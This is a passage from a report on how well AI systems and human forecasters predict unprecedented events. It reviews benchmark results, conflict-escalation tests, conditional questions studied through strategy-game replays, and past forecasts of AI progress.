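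The constant forecast had an advantage because the researchers calculated it from the outcomes, whereas a forecaster at the time would have had to estimate it. The models may also have had an advantage. The researchers treat all these questions as later than the models' training, but three of the four Claude models had training cutoffs after June 2025, one of them in January 2026. Only Claude Opus 4.1, with a cutoff in March 2025, was tested without this possible advantage, and it scored best.

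The study also compares prominent questions with obscure ones, measuring prominence by the amount of money traded. On older questions, which the models could have read about, the Claude models did at least as well on prominent questions as on obscure ones. On newer questions, they did worse on the prominent ones. Heavy coverage therefore seems to help a model recall events more than foresee them, although heavily traded questions may also be harder.

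Models also made more similar errors on the newer questions. The correlation between their squared errors rose from 0.42 to 0.62. Averaging several models should therefore help less on new events than on familiar ones.

Results by topic were also unstable here. On the same 34 geopolitics questions, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.229, so one model's record on a topic is weak evidence of how the next model will do on it.

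### The questions that most models got wrong

On 76 of FABench's 287 questions, about a quarter, the average model did worse than a constant forecast of 50%, with or without searching. On 28 of them, no model beat the constant forecast. These results are less bad than they sound, because even a forecaster who correctly gives every event a 75% chance will do worse than the constant forecast on the quarter of events that don't happen.

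BTF-2 has the same problem. The team chose 200 hard questions and ran Claude Opus 4.6 eight times on each. On 89 of them, all eight forecasts fell on the wrong side of 50%. Liptay and colleagues say they can't tell which of these outcomes were simply surprising and which the agent lacked the ability to predict. Finding out requires reading the agent's reasoning.

Wang and colleagues read the models' reasoning on eight FABench questions and found that the models used the past in different ways. Without a search, models relied on a long series of holds and gave a 60% to 83% probability that the Bank of Korea would hold its interest rate in July 2026. Searches showed that the committee's vote had been split and that inflation was rising. With this public evidence that the pattern was ending, all of the models lowered their probabilities to 30% or less, and the bank raised its rate.

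The models did worse when the public record was misleading. Disney's live-action *Moana* earned $43.1 million in its opening weekend. Industry forecasts had been far higher than $56.6 million, and the models gave a probability of between 72% and 99% that the film would pass $56.6 million. Some models also found pessimistic forecasts but treated them as unlikely extremes.

A third question was whether the US Mint would release a coin with Donald Trump's likeness by 15 September. The models took the timetable for one such coin, a gold one that would take months to produce, and applied it to all of them. They missed a one-dollar coin that the Mint released on a fast track. The two coins had the same subject and maker but different schedules, so their surface similarity misled the models.

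For BTF-2, expert forecasters reviewed 130 of Opus 4.6's weakest forecasts and judged most to be high quality, but found serious errors of strategic reasoning in 24. In some, the agent kept relying on a base rate after something had disrupted the process behind it, as with the EU sanctions. In others, it misjudged whether a leader would follow through on a threat.

One question was whether Nigeria's university lecturers would declare a nationwide strike of at least a week between mid-October and the end of 2025. Their union had just begun a two-week warning strike, and its president said of the next phase that there would be "no going back". Opus gave 72% in one run and 75% in another. A stronger system from FutureSearch gave 30%. Its reasons were that the union usually allows the government several weeks after a warning strike, that talks had made progress on five of seven demands, and that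 universities close at Christmas. The union suspended the warning strike on 22 October and signed an agreement in December.

Opus gave precedent too much weight in the sanctions case and too little in this one, so telling it to change that weight in either direction would have fixed one forecast and worsened the other.

### Conflicts that get little news coverage

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tests more directly whether the supply of information matters. For each of 22 countries, Nemkova divided the number of English-language news articles about the country by the number of violent events and protests there between 2020 and early 2026. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event and Israel had 63.9, a 224-fold gap. Nemkova classed seven countries as under-covered, including Myanmar, Somalia and Yemen, and four as over-covered (Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland).

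The models had to predict whether deaths from armed conflict in a given country would rise more than 30% above their recent level over the next 30 days. Deaths rose that much in 132 of the 660 test cases, which included 30 for each country. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o received only the country's name and the dates. For comparison, Nemkova trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on earlier months. It used eleven features of the previous 30 days, such as the number of deaths and whether they were increasing, but not the country's identity.

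Nemkova scored each method by F1, which combines the precision and recall of its predicted escalations:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Llama predicted escalation in all 210 under-covered cases. It therefore caught all 53 escalations, for a recall of 1, but its precision was 53/210, or 0.252. Its F1 was 0.403, the same as a program that always answers yes would get. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of the 120 cases from over-covered countries.

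| Method | Under-covered | Middle | Over-covered | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 | 0.333 |
| Regression on eleven features | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 | 0.402 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 | 0.333 |
| Llama, with event counts | 0.342 | 0.212 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o, with event counts | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.188 | 0.168 |

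Nemkova concludes that the models sort conflicts into categories rather than forecast them. In this report's terms, each model picked a reference class for the country and gave the same answer every month.

The regression had recent figures, but the test did not give them to the models. A country's name doesn't show whether this month is worse than last month, so a sensible forecaster with no news would give every month the same probability. GPT-4o answered "no" in all 120 cases from the over-covered countries and was right in 115, because there were only five escalations, four in Iran and one in Israel. F1 doesn't count correct predictions of no escalation, so GPT-4o got no credit for them.

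The results with event counts are stronger evidence against the models. When Nemkova added the number of violent events in each of three earlier months, both models' overall scores fell. The models seem to have been unable to judge the trend from a short series of numbers. The comparison with the regression was still unequal, since the regression also had figures for deaths and for the latest 30 days.

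The defaults also did not follow coverage exactly. Among countries with middling coverage, GPT-4o predicted escalation every month in Haiti and missed all eleven escalations in Ethiopia. The level of violence may matter as much as the amount of news about it. Deaths rose sharply in 25% of the under-covered cases and only 4% of the over-covered ones, so a model could arrive at these defaults using only rough information about which countries are violent.

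Both models are old, and neither could search for news. There is little newer evidence on conflict, and it comes mostly from well-covered places. FABench had only 15 questions on geopolitics, and the test of models on the 2026 war in the Middle East concerned one of the year's most heavily reported events. A fair repeat would test current agents, with a search tool, on the same 22 countries. Agents that read local languages, as Preseen's does, might narrow the gap, since Nemkova counted only English articles.

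### Events new to American politics

Some events are rare because the institutions that prevent them have usually held. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), a report on surveys of political scientists and the public, compares the Metaculus community's forecasts of such events in the United States with those of three AI systems, built by Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. The questions come from a Metaculus tournament on threats to democracy, and each covers the same event in two periods, 2025–2026 and 2027–2028.

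For 2027–2028, the community's forecasts and the median AI forecasts had a correlation of 0.88. For events that had not yet happened in 2025–2026, the correlation was 0.65, so people and AI systems agreed less about events without a recent instance. Part of the drop occurs because leaving out events that everyone expects to recur narrows the range of forecasts, which lowers the correlation.

Forecasts could differ widely even when a similar event had happened recently. At least two judges or legislators were victims of murder or attempted murder in 2025–2026. FutureSearch put the probability of this happening again in 2027–2028 at 87%, Metaculus at 79%, Mantic at 50% and Preseen at 27%.

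For 2025–2026 the correlation was only 0.30, mostly because forecasters disagreed about whether some events had already happened. The table gives six examples. An anti-SLAPP law protects people from lawsuits meant to silence them.

| Event in 2025–2026 | Metaculus | Mantic | Preseen | FutureSearch | Status in the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior officer joins a campaign or takes a civilian post | 7% | 24% | 100% | 99% | Happened |
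| Agency gives a $100 million benefit to a donor linked to the president | 13% | 31% | 97% | 92% | Happened |
| A state loses its anti-SLAPP law | 3% | 5% | 98% | 61% | Open |
| Justice Department announces a case against a leading opponent | 45% | 41% | 84% | 89% | Open |
| President's net worth reaches four times its earlier value | 33% | 6% | 9% | 5% | Open |
| Two or more losing candidates refuse to concede | 17% | 42% | 26% | 37% | Open |

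The AI systems' written explanations used past cases mainly as evidence that a question was already settled. Preseen and FutureSearch both cited Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral who had filed to run for Congress less than six months after leaving active duty. Metaculus then resolved that question as yes. FutureSearch also found a contract that the Department of Homeland Security had awarded to GEO Group, a company that had given $1 million to a political group linked to the president.

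Bright Line Watch thought the same habit produced errors. The cases that the systems cited on the anti-SLAPP and Justice Department questions did not persuade it to recommend a resolution. Preseen's 98% forecast on the anti-SLAPP question will prove either very accurate or badly wrong when the period ends. The pattern resembles Sen and colleagues' experiment, in which most models easily found the right story but also accepted stories that didn't fit.

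Checking whether an event has already happened is closer to a legal search than to reasoning by analogy. The question about refusing to concede is closer to reasoning by analogy, because it would be decided by elections that had not yet taken place. The AI systems gave probabilities between 26% and 42%, while the community gave 17% and political scientists gave 14%, after an adjustment for their record of excessive pessimism. The community gave a 45% chance that an official would order law enforcement not to enforce a court order in 2027–2028, far above the 11% to 24% given by the AI systems and the experts' adjusted forecasts.

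These figures show how far the forecasts agree, and their accuracy will become clear only as the questions resolve. According to Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), Mantic's forecasts are from 16 June and the Metaculus figures are from 11 August, so some gaps may reflect news from the weeks between.

### Models that stop at a chosen date

A model trained only on text from before a chosen date would be the cleanest way to test forecasts of unprecedented events, because it couldn't have read about the outcomes. An early cutoff would also solve the shortage of questions. A cutoff in April 2026 leaves only a few months of events to ask about, while a cutoff in 1914 leaves more than a century, including two world wars and the first nuclear weapons. Researchers could collect hundreds of events with close precedents, loose precedents and no agreed precedents, and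 compare the model's accuracy on each group.

GPT-1914 is a small model of this kind, trained on books published between 1880 and 1914. Training took 90 hours on eight processors, and Underwood and colleagues put the cost at $1,440. When GPT-1914 continued the passages that GPT-4o had failed on, the dating program placed most of its writing in the early twentieth century. On a measure of distance from period prose, where 0 means identical, GPT-1914 scored 0.006 and GPT-4o scored 0.310.

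But the model's prose often makes little sense. In a passage about photography, it wrote that the exposure "must not exceed one second at least". A model this weak couldn't forecast much, whatever precedents it knew.

Researchers could test a better model with the same cutoff on the 1918 influenza pandemic. The books it was trained on would cover the "Russian influenza" of 1889–90 but not the later pandemic. Researchers could describe the first cases of 1918 and ask how many people would die and which age groups would suffer most. They could then add the early reports that the disease was killing the young and strong, and see whether the model moved away from the older precedent. They would also need to ask ordinary questions, such as next year's wheat price, to tell whether a failure came from the lack of precedents or from general weakness.

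Keeping later knowledge out of such a model is difficult. A later preface in a reprint or a wrong date in a library catalogue could let it in. Developers also usually train a model to answer questions by showing it example conversations, and no genuine conversations exist between a person of 1914 and a modern questioner. Modern examples could bring modern assumptions with them. It is also unclear whether models trained only on old books can reason as well as models trained on the whole web, because old books provide much less text to learn from.

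Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed an ambitious version of the test, The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. Researchers would train a model only on what was known in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Physicists could check the answer exactly, which is rarely possible with a historical analogy. But a single question can't show whether a model's probabilities are accurate. The training text would also contain part of the solution, because Einstein had proposed in 1907 that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and in 1911 he used the idea to argue that gravity bends light.

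## Hypothetical questions and forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have very few precedents for hypothetical questions and questions about AI progress, however much history they know. Hypothetical questions concern what would follow from an event that may never happen. AI has a short history that may be a poor guide to next year, so forecasters often have no agreed reference class for questions about its progress.

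### Conditional questions and causal questions

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens. Alexander's example is whether a bad economy in 2027 is more likely if the Democrats win the 2026 election. People who ask this usually want to know whether a Democratic win would harm the economy, which is a *causal question*. The two questions can have different answers, because a bad economy in 2026 could both turn voters against a Republican president and last into 2027.

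Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose the election result has no effect on the economy at all.

| Economy in 2026 | Chance of this | Chance that Democrats then win | Chance of a bad economy in 2027, whoever wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 40% | 80% | 70% |
| Good | 60% | 30% | 20% |

The chance that the economy is bad and the Democrats win is 32% (0.4 × 0.8), and the chance that it is good and they win is 18% (0.6 × 0.3). If they win, the chance of a bad economy in 2027 is (0.32 × 0.7 + 0.18 × 0.2)/0.5, or 52%. If they lose, the same calculation gives 28%. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but the 24-point gap between them is not evidence of how the Democrats would affect the economy.

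A forecaster can get closer to the causal answer by holding the common cause fixed. Within each row of the table, the chance of a bad economy is the same whoever wins, so the gap disappears. The experts Alexander spoke to suggest fixing many background variables at once. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people to forecast one by one but feasible for an AI system. At least one company already tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works.

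The method works only if the forecaster includes every important common cause and leaves out anything the election itself changes, such as the stock market's reaction to the result. It also has few precedents to draw on, because the United States has held only 60 presidential elections. Almost all of the 1,024 combinations have never occurred, so a model has to fill them in by reasoning about causes.

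Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND argue in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) that officials underuse forecasts because a 20% chance of some event doesn't tell them whether a particular policy would change that chance. They recommend conditional questions, but officials need to know what a policy would cause. FutureSearch separates these two kinds of question in *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, with one tool for events that the customer only observes and another for choices that the customer controls.

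The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025. According to Alexander, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand the concept. The size of the gap is unknown, because Alexander gives no figures and the institute does not appear to have published the study. The experts expected the skill to improve gradually. They thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and would not guess how it compared with the average smart person.

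### Replaying a strategy game

Real history happens once, so nobody can observe how 2027 would have gone under the other party. The institute's researchers avoid this problem by using *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, in which rival civilisations found cities, develop technologies and fight wars. They can load a saved game, change one thing and play on.

Lee, Merrill and Karger described a first version in *ForecastBench-Sim* (June 2026). A model reads a report on a game at turn 60 and forecasts what will happen later. The researchers then copy the saved game and either switch one civilisation's government to a republic or add 500 gold to its treasury. The model forecasts the altered game, and the researchers continue it to see what happens.

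For both changes, telling the models about the change brought all nine models' forecasts closer, on average, to the outcome of the altered game. The researchers also gave Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the nine, a meaningless condition to check whether the word "if" alone affected its answers. Its Brier score barely changed, from 0.169 to 0.165. When the condition was the change of government, its score worsened to 0.360, well above the 0.25 for always answering 50%. This is compatible with the nine models' improvement if the new government made the game much harder to predict and the models allowed for only part of the difference.

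Ten people also tried 24 of the questions, and their average forecast did no better than spreading probability evenly over the possible answers. That pilot is too small to show how models compare with people.

### Learning a fact and revising a forecast

In a larger version from November, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on eight *Freeciv* games. They replayed each game 1,000 times from turn 60 with different random events, so they could compare a forecast with an event's true probability instead of a single outcome. For example, if a war breaks out in 300 of the replays, its probability is about 30%.

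For each conditional question, the models forecast an event, learned one fact about turns 61 to 90, such as that a civilisation had lost three cities, and then forecast the event again. The researchers calculated the true probability from the replays in which that fact held. The test included 400 pairs of question and fact. The table gives the average squared gap between the forecast and the true probability, and the square root of that average as a typical error in percentage points.

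| Forecast | Average squared gap | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Average model, after learning the fact | 0.119 | 34 points |
| Base rate from the other games, ignoring the fact | 0.064 | 25 points |
| True probability before the fact, ignoring the fact | 0.015 | 12 points |

No model beat the base rate. On the 185 pairs where the fact mattered most, the models revised in the right direction between 86% and 94% of the time. But they revised by the wrong amount, and on average their second forecasts were no better than their first. They did worst on the 56 pairs where the fact concerned the same quantity as the question, for example when they learned that a civilisation had lost three cities and had to forecast how many it would have later. On these pairs, the new information made their forecasts clearly worse.

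The last row of the table suggests that the conditional step was not the main problem. A forecaster who knew the right starting probability and ignored the news would have easily beaten every model. The models' first forecasts were far off. The models also failed to beat the base rate on 750 ordinary questions about the same games, where the best model's squared gap was 0.103, compared with 0.074 for the base rate.

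The institute's earlier test suggested that models misunderstand hypotheticals. These results don't settle whether they do, because the models learned that something had happened and were not asked to imagine that it might. Revising a forecast after news is probably an easier task to understand than answering a hypothetical question.

The comparison with the base rate also puts the models at some disadvantage. The base rate came from thousands of replays that the models did not have access to, and is in effect a well-chosen reference class. The models had only a text report of about 4,900 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which left out some of what the saved game contained, and they ran at their lowest reasoning settings. Still, the result contrasts sharply with live tournaments, where bots perform nearly as well as professionals and can look up news, past records and other people's forecasts.

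### The leader who falls behind

In another *Freeciv* study, *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026), six models compared pairs of positions and predicted which would end with the higher score. In 26% of pairs, the position that was ahead at the time finished behind. The researchers call these *scoreboard traps*. The models were right on 77% to 82% of the other pairs but on only 26% to 34% of the traps, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

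The models seem to have relied heavily on the visible score, a surface feature, and given too little weight to whatever was going to reverse it. Traps made up 26% of the pairs, so a rule that always picked the current leader would get 74% right. The models' results imply an overall accuracy between 64% and 70%, which means they were wrong more often than right when they picked against the leader.

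### Rare events and vaccines

Replays also let researchers ask many questions about rare events. Lee, Merrill and colleagues did this with Micropolis, the open-source release of the city-building game SimCity, which has fires, plane crashes and other disasters. They selected 940 questions about events that happened in at most 5% of replays. The true chance averaged 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated less. Some of the overestimation comes from the selection, because a forecaster who errs in both directions will look too high on questions chosen for having low answers.

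The models did better on a causal question about epidemics. The researchers used a disease simulator called Starsim to create four regions of 5,000 people, each with a disease that spread at a different speed. The models received the number of infections up to day 20 and forecast how many more people would catch the disease by day 40 or day 60. They then forecast again for a scenario in which, on day 21, 25%, 50% or 90% of the population would get a vaccine that cuts the chance of infection by 95% at each exposure.

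All 23 models in the analysis beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. Their mean error was about 0.70, compared with 2.86 for that forecast. Errors were largest when the vaccine reached only a quarter of people and smallest when it reached 90%, probably because an epidemic that stops almost completely is easy to predict.

The models could reason from causes here, because epidemiologists have standard equations for how a disease spreads and the report gave the figures those equations need. Most models still did not use this information fully. In the case without the vaccine, only 7 of 24 beat a forecast that applied the equations to the same report. No such equations exist for wars or elections, so success with epidemics is weak evidence of how well models answer political hypotheticals.

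### What forecasters expected of AI in 2022

People have made real forecasts of AI progress, a subject on which the past has often been a poor guide. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later happened.

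| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (school to postgraduate exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Superforecasters and experts both expected slower AI progress than occurred, and superforecasters were further off. But both groups overestimated progress in some other technologies. Superforecasters' median forecast was that direct air capture would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

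Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. As individuals, neither group beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

A later group forecast benchmark scores much more accurately. A review by the research organisation Epoch AI covers 421 people who made forecasts for the end of 2025, most of them recruited through the newsletter and social media posts of the website AI Digest. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they were more confident of rapid progress than most people.

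| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
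| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, somewhat high on SWE-Bench Verified and far too low on Cybench and revenue. Respondents had some help on FrontierMath because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score to 24% around the time of the survey. The median respondent also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, but OpenAI did raise it.

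The writer Benjamin Todd joined a separate forecasting panel in August 2025 and later compared the predictions with what happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel.

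The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median estimate was that AI would solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. In summer 2026, Alexander reports, top human and AI forecasters both still put the chance that AI would solve one that year at only 5%, but in September AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

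### Were they using slower years?

One explanation is that forecasters chose the wrong reference class and averaged over years when AI improved more slowly. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, as it did, or return to the earlier rate, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the two.

Todd also treated equal gains in percentage points as equal progress. A score that rises from 2% to 4% in one year will reach 10% after three more years if it keeps adding two points a year, but 32% if it keeps doubling. Both forecasts fit the same early data, so choosing between them depends on which precedent the forecaster thinks applies.

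Epoch AI's reading of respondents' reasons supports this explanation for revenue. Many respondents assumed that past growth of two to three times a year would continue. Tripling the corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion would give $19.2 billion, but revenue grew about 4.8 times. Models that use computing power to estimate when AI will arrive had a similar error. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a critic found that two of the best-known models had underestimated the yearly growth in *effective compute*, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.

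The 5% forecast also looks as if it was based on slower years. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved one Millennium Problem in 26 years, a rate of about 4% a year, or 2% for half a year. The forecasters' figure was higher but of the same order, even though AI was by then advancing rapidly on hard mathematics. Alexander doesn't give the forecasters' reasoning, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

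This explanation could fit almost any forecast that was too low, because a critic can always find slower years to blame. The best way to check it is to read the reasons forecasters wrote down beforehand, but only a few dozen of the 421 people in Epoch AI's review gave reasons for their Cybench or revenue forecasts.

### Was it bad luck?

Events with a 5% chance do happen, so a good forecaster who gives many such forecasts will sometimes look foolish. The 2022 figures can be used to test this idea if each is read as the chance of a result at least as good as the one that occurred.

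If the four AI results were independent and the superforecasters' probabilities were right, all four would happen about once in 32,000 attempts. With the experts' probabilities, it would be about once in 500. But the general pace of AI progress affects all four, so they are not independent. In the extreme case, either all four would happen or none would, depending on that pace. The chance of all four could then be as high as the lowest of their individual probabilities, which is 2.3% for superforecasters (1 in 43) and 8.6% for experts (1 in 12).

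Bad luck is therefore a reasonable explanation for the experts' misses, but a strained one for the superforecasters'. Because the questions share a cause, the four misses are closer to one mistake than to four. Shared causes also make it harder to learn from AI forecasts, since dozens of resolved questions may provide only a few independent lessons.

Bad luck is a less plausible explanation when forecasters make the same error in separate rounds. Forecasters had predicted scores on MATH and MMLU before the 2022 tournament, and *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the actual results were in the far upper tail of their predictions. Most of the misses in 2025 and 2026 were in the same direction, so bad luck would have had to last about five years to explain the pattern.

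It is also unclear how much the answers to these questions depend on chance. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* contrasts them with sport, where rules keep teams evenly matched and results uncertain. Whether AI will take most jobs by 2050 may depend mainly on facts about AI and economics that a forecaster who knew enough could work out. On such questions, forecasters who give a low probability to something that happens more often lacked knowledge than had bad luck.

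### Did they assume that little would change?

Good forecasters learn to favour the status quo, and Metaculus instructs its simple bots to do so. This works on most questions, and in the 2022 tournament the rule of assuming no change did at least as well as the typical individual. But the habit could be harmful in a field that changes quickly.

The numbers only partly support this. The respondents in Epoch AI's review expected the best FrontierMath score to rise from 2% to 40% in a year, so they were far from assuming no change. The 2022 forecasters expected too much change in climate technology. Superforecasters were also not always the most cautious about AI. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that their median forecast for when AI would beat the human baseline on ForecastBench was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public.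 AI had probably matched that baseline by July 2026.

The habit fits better with yes-or-no questions about something happening for the first time, such as an Olympiad gold medal or a solved Millennium Problem. These questions have no trend to extend, and a forecaster who has never seen the event tends to start with a probability near zero. Models may not always share this tendency, since they gave rare events in Micropolis too high a probability. The two findings are hard to compare, because the Micropolis models had no tools and no record of how such forecasts had turned out.

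### How large were the errors?

Alexander notes that some experts don't think there is anything to explain, and some evidence supports them. In about 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later judged their forecasts, taken as a whole, to be "just right". The median respondent in Epoch AI's survey was within ten percentage points of the actual results on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Verified. Todd also says most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far.

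Some forecasters overestimated AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI automating its own research within about two years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped create the scenario, later raised the estimate to about 75%. Todd finds that company leaders were also slightly too optimistic, since what they said would happen in six months typically took six to 18 months.

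These examples weaken the claim that everyone underestimated AI. The people who came closest on benchmarks knew the field well and could extend an existing series of scores. But the superforecasters, whose accuracy matters most here, did worst on AI in 2022 despite their excellent general record. This is a reason to doubt that a good record on ordinary questions carries over to a field whose pace is changing.

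The pattern does not always hold. Although Cybench had a series of past scores, forecasters still missed by 20 points, apparently because many thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on a test of hacking skill. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected advanced AI before 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

Longer-range forecasts are even harder to judge. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers' median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys held one year apart. They also conclude that too few forecasts in the field have resolved to show whether anyone's probabilities are reliable.

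Predicting benchmark scores well may also become less useful. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a story written in 2021 about how AI would develop up to 2026. The story correctly predicted chatbots that write notes to themselves and then become agents, but most of its claims about politics and culture turned out to be wrong. Nardo argues that AI's future now depends more on politics and the economy, where extending past trends often gives wrong predictions.

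### Predicting where research will go

Researchers forecasting AI progress have to judge which problem will matter next, as well as predict scores. ForeSci, a 2026 benchmark, uses 500 tasks in four fast-moving areas of AI to test whether AI agents can make this judgment. A task might ask which bottleneck to attack or which direction a project should take. The agent receives papers from before a cutoff date, and the benchmark's designers use later papers only to check the answer.

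The designers compared language models working alone, models with a system for retrieving relevant papers, and three kinds of research agent. The agents were better than the retrieval system at showing the evidence behind their answers. But their answers matched later research only modestly better than those of the models alone, and the gain varied by task.

Agents often cited relevant papers and then predicted the wrong research topic. Similarly, in the forecast about EU sanctions, the agent found the September package and the deadline but gave them almost no weight. The designers reduced the problem by adding task-specific checks that compared the evidence with the final decision.

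Hiding later papers does not remove leakage if a model's training text included them, and this could inflate the scores of models working alone in particular. ForeSci also avoids unpredictable events by design, building each task from lines of research and other signals that were already visible before the cutoff. A good score would therefore show that an agent can tell which existing lines of work will grow, but not that it could have foreseen a result like the Navier–Stokes solution, which most forecasters thought was decades away.
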